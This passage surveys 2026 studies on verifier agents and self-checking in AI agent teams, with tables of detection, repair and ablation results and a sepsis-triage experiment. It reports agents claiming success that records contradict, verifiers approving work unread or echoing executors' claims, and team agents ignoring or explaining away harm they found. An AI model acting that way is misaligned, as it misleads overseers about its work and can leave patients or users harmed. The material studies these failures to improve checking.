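| Correct runs spoiled | 2 | 4.5 |
| Net change in successes | +16 | −1.5 |
| Removed share | 27% | −15% |

At these rates, the verifier does more harm than good once more than about 86% of the work is correct before the check. A better team needs a verifier with fewer false alarms, because more of its work is correct and could be wrongly flagged.

A verifier that detects failures but doesn't repair them leaves the success rate unchanged. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested such a verifier on customer-service tasks such as returns and order changes. After an agent had finished, a second call to the same model read at most the last eight messages and accepted or rejected the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). The system therefore accepted a wrong result in 21.0% of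 runs instead of 57.2%, for less than one cent per run.

But nobody repaired the rejected work, so r was zero, and by the time it was rejected an agent might already have issued a refund or cancelled an order. Such a check is worth having if accepting a mistake would do serious harm. Zhang, Xu and Chen tried to raise the success rate by giving agents a plan written for the task. The rate was 7.2 percentage points higher than with shuffled policy text of the same length (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4).

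### Agents that check their own work

The most detailed measurements of detection and repair come from agents working alone. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran ten models three times each on 89 command-line tasks. They found the first point where an agent had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment, and graded it with the official tests. This let them compare the agent's own check with the official result.

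The agents checked their solution in 99.5% of cases, although their basic instructions didn't tell them to. They caught 61% of the wrong solutions and passed 90% of the correct ones. Still, only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct, because only 32% of the first solutions were correct.

The next table shows five of the ten models. The last column is the reduction in failures between the first solution and the final one, calculated from the success rates.

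| Model | First solution correct | Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Final success | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% | 17% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 56.9% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 77.2% | 62% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% | 58% |
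| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 57.3% | 37% |

The stronger models detected a smaller share of their errors but repaired far more of the ones they found. The errors they still make are probably subtler, whereas a weak model often produces output that visibly breaks and then can't fix it.

The last column overstates the effect of verification. For GPT-5.5, multiplying the detection rate by the repair rate gives only 37%, so much of the 58% must have another source. Presumably the agents kept improving solutions even when their first check had found no errors. The starting point also inflates the figure, because a "complete solution" can be a first draft. In one run it was a mathematical proof that didn't compile, and the agent corrected it after reading the error message, which most programmers would consider part of writing the proof rather than reviewing it.

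These rates may not carry over to a team. A separate verifier can look at the work afresh, but another agent then has to accept its findings and change the work, and agents in failed runs often ignored contrary evidence they already had. The rates are also somewhat uncertain, because language models labelled where each solution was complete and what the check had found. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three labelling models were right 77% to 87% of the time.

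Training can improve self-checking. Luo, Wei and colleagues let small Qwen models write a first solution, had a stronger model check and repair it, and trained the small models on those checks and repairs. The 27-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 46.4% to 63.3%, cutting its failures by 31%. Training on complete runs by the stronger model cut them by only 16%. Part of the gain from training on checks and repairs came from better first solutions. The models trained this way turned a correct first solution into a wrong final one in fewer than 2% of runs.

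### Teams with the verifier taken out

Removing a verifier from a working team is a more direct test of its value. Three studies from 2026 did this and disagreed on whether the verifier helped.

The first team, from *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), plans, researches and writes illustrated reports. Its verifier checks each plan and each package of evidence and sends back whatever fails. Without the verifier, 14 of 100 tasks stopped during planning because of unreadable output, repetition or faulty tool calls. Another 18 stopped during research, so the team finished 68 reports.

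That result measures whether runs finished, not whether their reports were correct. A run that stopped over a misplaced bracket may have contained good research. Most of the agents used Qwen3-32B, a small open model from 2025. A newer model would probably make fewer formatting mistakes, so the verifier would have fewer runs to fix.

Citation accuracy, which is closer to a test of correctness, was 87.5% with the verifier and 30.3% in the 68 reports finished without it, so the verifier cut the rate of bad citations by about 82%. It also led the researcher agents to run 12.8 searches per task instead of 5.1, and some of the improvement may come from the extra searching. The verifier combined fixed rules about format and tool use with a language model's judgement, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

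In the second team, a coding agent solves problems in operations research, such as scheduling surgeries or routing vehicles. *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added several kinds of checking, including an "isolated challenger", an agent that starts with a fresh context, reads the original task and looks for requirements that the solution breaks. The full system passed five of six hard problems, but it passed none without the challenger.

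A fresh reader might help because an agent's own checks can repeat the mistakes in its program. In one surgery scheduling problem, several operating rooms shared a single robotic instrument. The agent overlooked this in both its program and its checks, so a schedule that needed the instrument in two rooms at once passed. Ma and colleagues call this a correlated specification error. The librarian's tester made the same kind of mistake by relying on the planner's note.

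But Ma and colleagues say that six problems are too few to establish how much each component contributes, and these six were not typical. The full system passed five of the six (83%) but only 35% of all 34 hard problems. The researchers also kept the full system's original results and ran only the reduced versions again, so if the original runs on these six were lucky, every component will look more valuable than it is. Removing any one of three other components also cut the passes from five to two or three.

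Results on the whole benchmark suggest a much smaller effect. With all its components, the system passed 46 of 107 problems, compared with a published result of 38 for OpenAI's Codex using the same model. That is 12% fewer failures, and the challenger accounts for only part of the reduction. Even the 12% may be too high, because the developers had studied failures on these problems while building the system.

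The third study has a larger sample and found the opposite. In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) put a planner, an executor and a verifier in separate containers so that no agent could do another's job. The planner reads the full requirements, the executor works from a brief, and the verifier compares the executor's evidence with the requirements. On 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points.

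Another experiment in the same study helps explain this. The researchers mixed models from three companies and compared each verifier's verdict with an automatic grader's. When verifiers gave a verdict on failing work, they approved it 49.4% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash approved 77%, so the verifier in the team that did better without one may have caught as little as 23% of failing work. Every model's false alarm rate was below 19%. Verifiers often gave no verdict, and counting those 942 cases as refusals to approve lowers the overall share of failing work approved to 22.3%.

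Some verifiers approved the work without opening the evidence, some repeated the executor's claim that it was finished, and others tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it. Agents representing different parties never checked each other's facts unprompted, but these verifiers often failed to check even though they were explicitly told to.

The effect of the full team depended on how well a single agent did. On the fifth of tasks where a single agent scored lowest, the team beat it by 15.7 points. On the three-fifths where it scored highest, the team trailed by about 7 to 10 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that verifiers disturb work that would have passed on those tasks, which fits the formula. Chance could explain some of the pattern, because the lowest group includes tasks on which the single agent was unlucky.

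The research team's verifier probably did well because so many of the team's runs failed in easily visible ways, and because it could send work back at every stage. Judging whether a finished program meets all its requirements is harder. MathChat's separate verifier added almost nothing with GPT-4.

### What a verifier needs to know

A verdict can be no better than the requirements and evidence behind it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, studied this with a coding agent that writes a checking program for a task before anyone has attempted it. The resulting program isn't a verifier agent, but it needs the same information. Veritas gives the coding agent three things:

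- An evidence header lists what the program will be able to see, such as the conversation and the database before and after. If the database can settle a question, the conversation can't overrule it.
- A library of domain rules supplies obligations that the task doesn't mention, such as an airline's baggage policy.
- Nine authoring principles tell the agent, among other things, to judge outcomes, to accept correct work in an unexpected form, and to fail work that only claims to be finished.

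The researchers measured agreement with κ*, the Cohen's kappa between a program's verdicts and the official ones, counting every missing verdict as an error. They removed one component at a time and tested the programs on 166 attempts at 58 airline and banking tasks.

| Version | κ* |
|---|---|
| Full Veritas | 0.787 |
| Without the evidence header | 0.726 |
| Without the domain rules | 0.472 |
| Without the authoring principles | 0.250 |
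| Coding agent with none of the three | 0.563 |

Two runs of the same setup differed by as much as 0.083, so the small drop without the evidence header could be chance, but the other two drops are much larger. Without the authoring principles, the agent did worse than with no help, because it treated the extra rules as extra demands and rejected correct work. A longer list of requirements can make a verifier worse if the verifier has no guidance on how strictly to apply them.

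In one airline task, a missing rule caused a false alarm. A customer with silver membership wanted a basic-economy ticket with all her free baggage. Without the library, a coding agent wrote a checking program that assumed basic economy included no free bags, so it rejected a correct booking with one free bag. With the three additions, the same agent found a rule that ties the allowance to membership, and its program accepted the booking.

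A verifier's verdict can depend on which evidence it checks. In a banking task, an agent had to verify a customer's identity and record that it had done so. In one attempt, the conversation included the customer's date of birth, but the database held no record of the check. The program written without Veritas accepted the conversation as proof, while the Veritas program looked for the record and rejected the attempt.

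Agents often claim success when the system's records contradict them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a rate of 3% where an independent process can verify an agent's actions, and 44% to 52% where only the agent acts. The tasks also differ between these settings, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of verification alone.

Even with all three additions, Veritas was too strict on harder tasks. On Terminal-Bench, its programs rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of damaged solutions, but they accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions. At that rate, if a team got 90 of 100 runs right, the programs would wrongly reject about 50 of those 90. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that 88% to 96% of false rejections by generated checking programs came from programs that rejected every attempt at their task. A developer could find and discard these programs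 by testing them on one known correct solution, but a new task rarely comes with one.

The verifiers in TeamBench mostly made the opposite mistake, approving work they should have rejected. The confident report they read from another agent may have swayed them. A program written in advance can't be swayed, but its author had to guess what a correct solution would look like and may have ruled out valid alternatives.

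Official graders can also be lenient. Zhang, Bai and colleagues checked 146 airline and banking tasks and found 24 where an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison. In another 33, the grader accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. They left these tasks out of their experiment. Where a study keeps such tasks, some of a verifier's "false alarms" will be errors the grader missed.

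### When checking is nobody's job

Every agent in a team may be able to test the finished product and still leave the testing to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The manager split the program into eight modules, one for each coder.

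The task was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. The safety score was the share of cases caught. In a second task, a news recommender, it was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The researchers ran each setup about 30 times with each of five models.

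The table shows how many points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the models.

| Change | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Named safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

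The safety lead was a coder the manager put in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to edit any file. The safety document specified what the complete system had to achieve. The manager wrote it before dividing the work and shared it with every coder.

The lead alone closed the whole gap to a single agent's performance on the sepsis task, but only 12% of it on the recommender task. The document alone closed 63% of the gap on sepsis and 43% on the recommender. Using both gave the best results on both tasks, but left about a third of the gap on the recommender.

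Having the manager, the other coders or dedicated agents review modules did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The effect of the group chat was inconsistent. On sepsis, it added 54 points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and took away 3 with Opus 4.6. The gap between a team and a single agent was just as unpredictable. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on sepsis (59 points) and the smallest on the recommender (3 points).

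To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the logs. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data and so to see that it missed patients. Those that did see the problem were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for bystanders in a group each waiting for another to act.

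On sepsis, these differences account for most of the gap. When the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage shrank by 84%, from 24.1 points to 3.9. On the recommender it shrank by only 16%, so something else must explain most of that gap. The 84% doesn't prove that these steps caused the difference, because the researchers randomly assigned the team structures but not the testing. Sonnet also knew how each run had ended when it labelled the logs, although it had to quote evidence for every label.

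The safety document hardly changed how often agents tested the program. Instead, it seems to have made them more cautious in writing their own modules. This raises the safety score but doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes, because the score ignores patients whom the program treats needlessly, and a program that treated everyone would score 100%. The gains in the table therefore show how far each change moved a team towards one of two conflicting goals, not what share of failures it removed.
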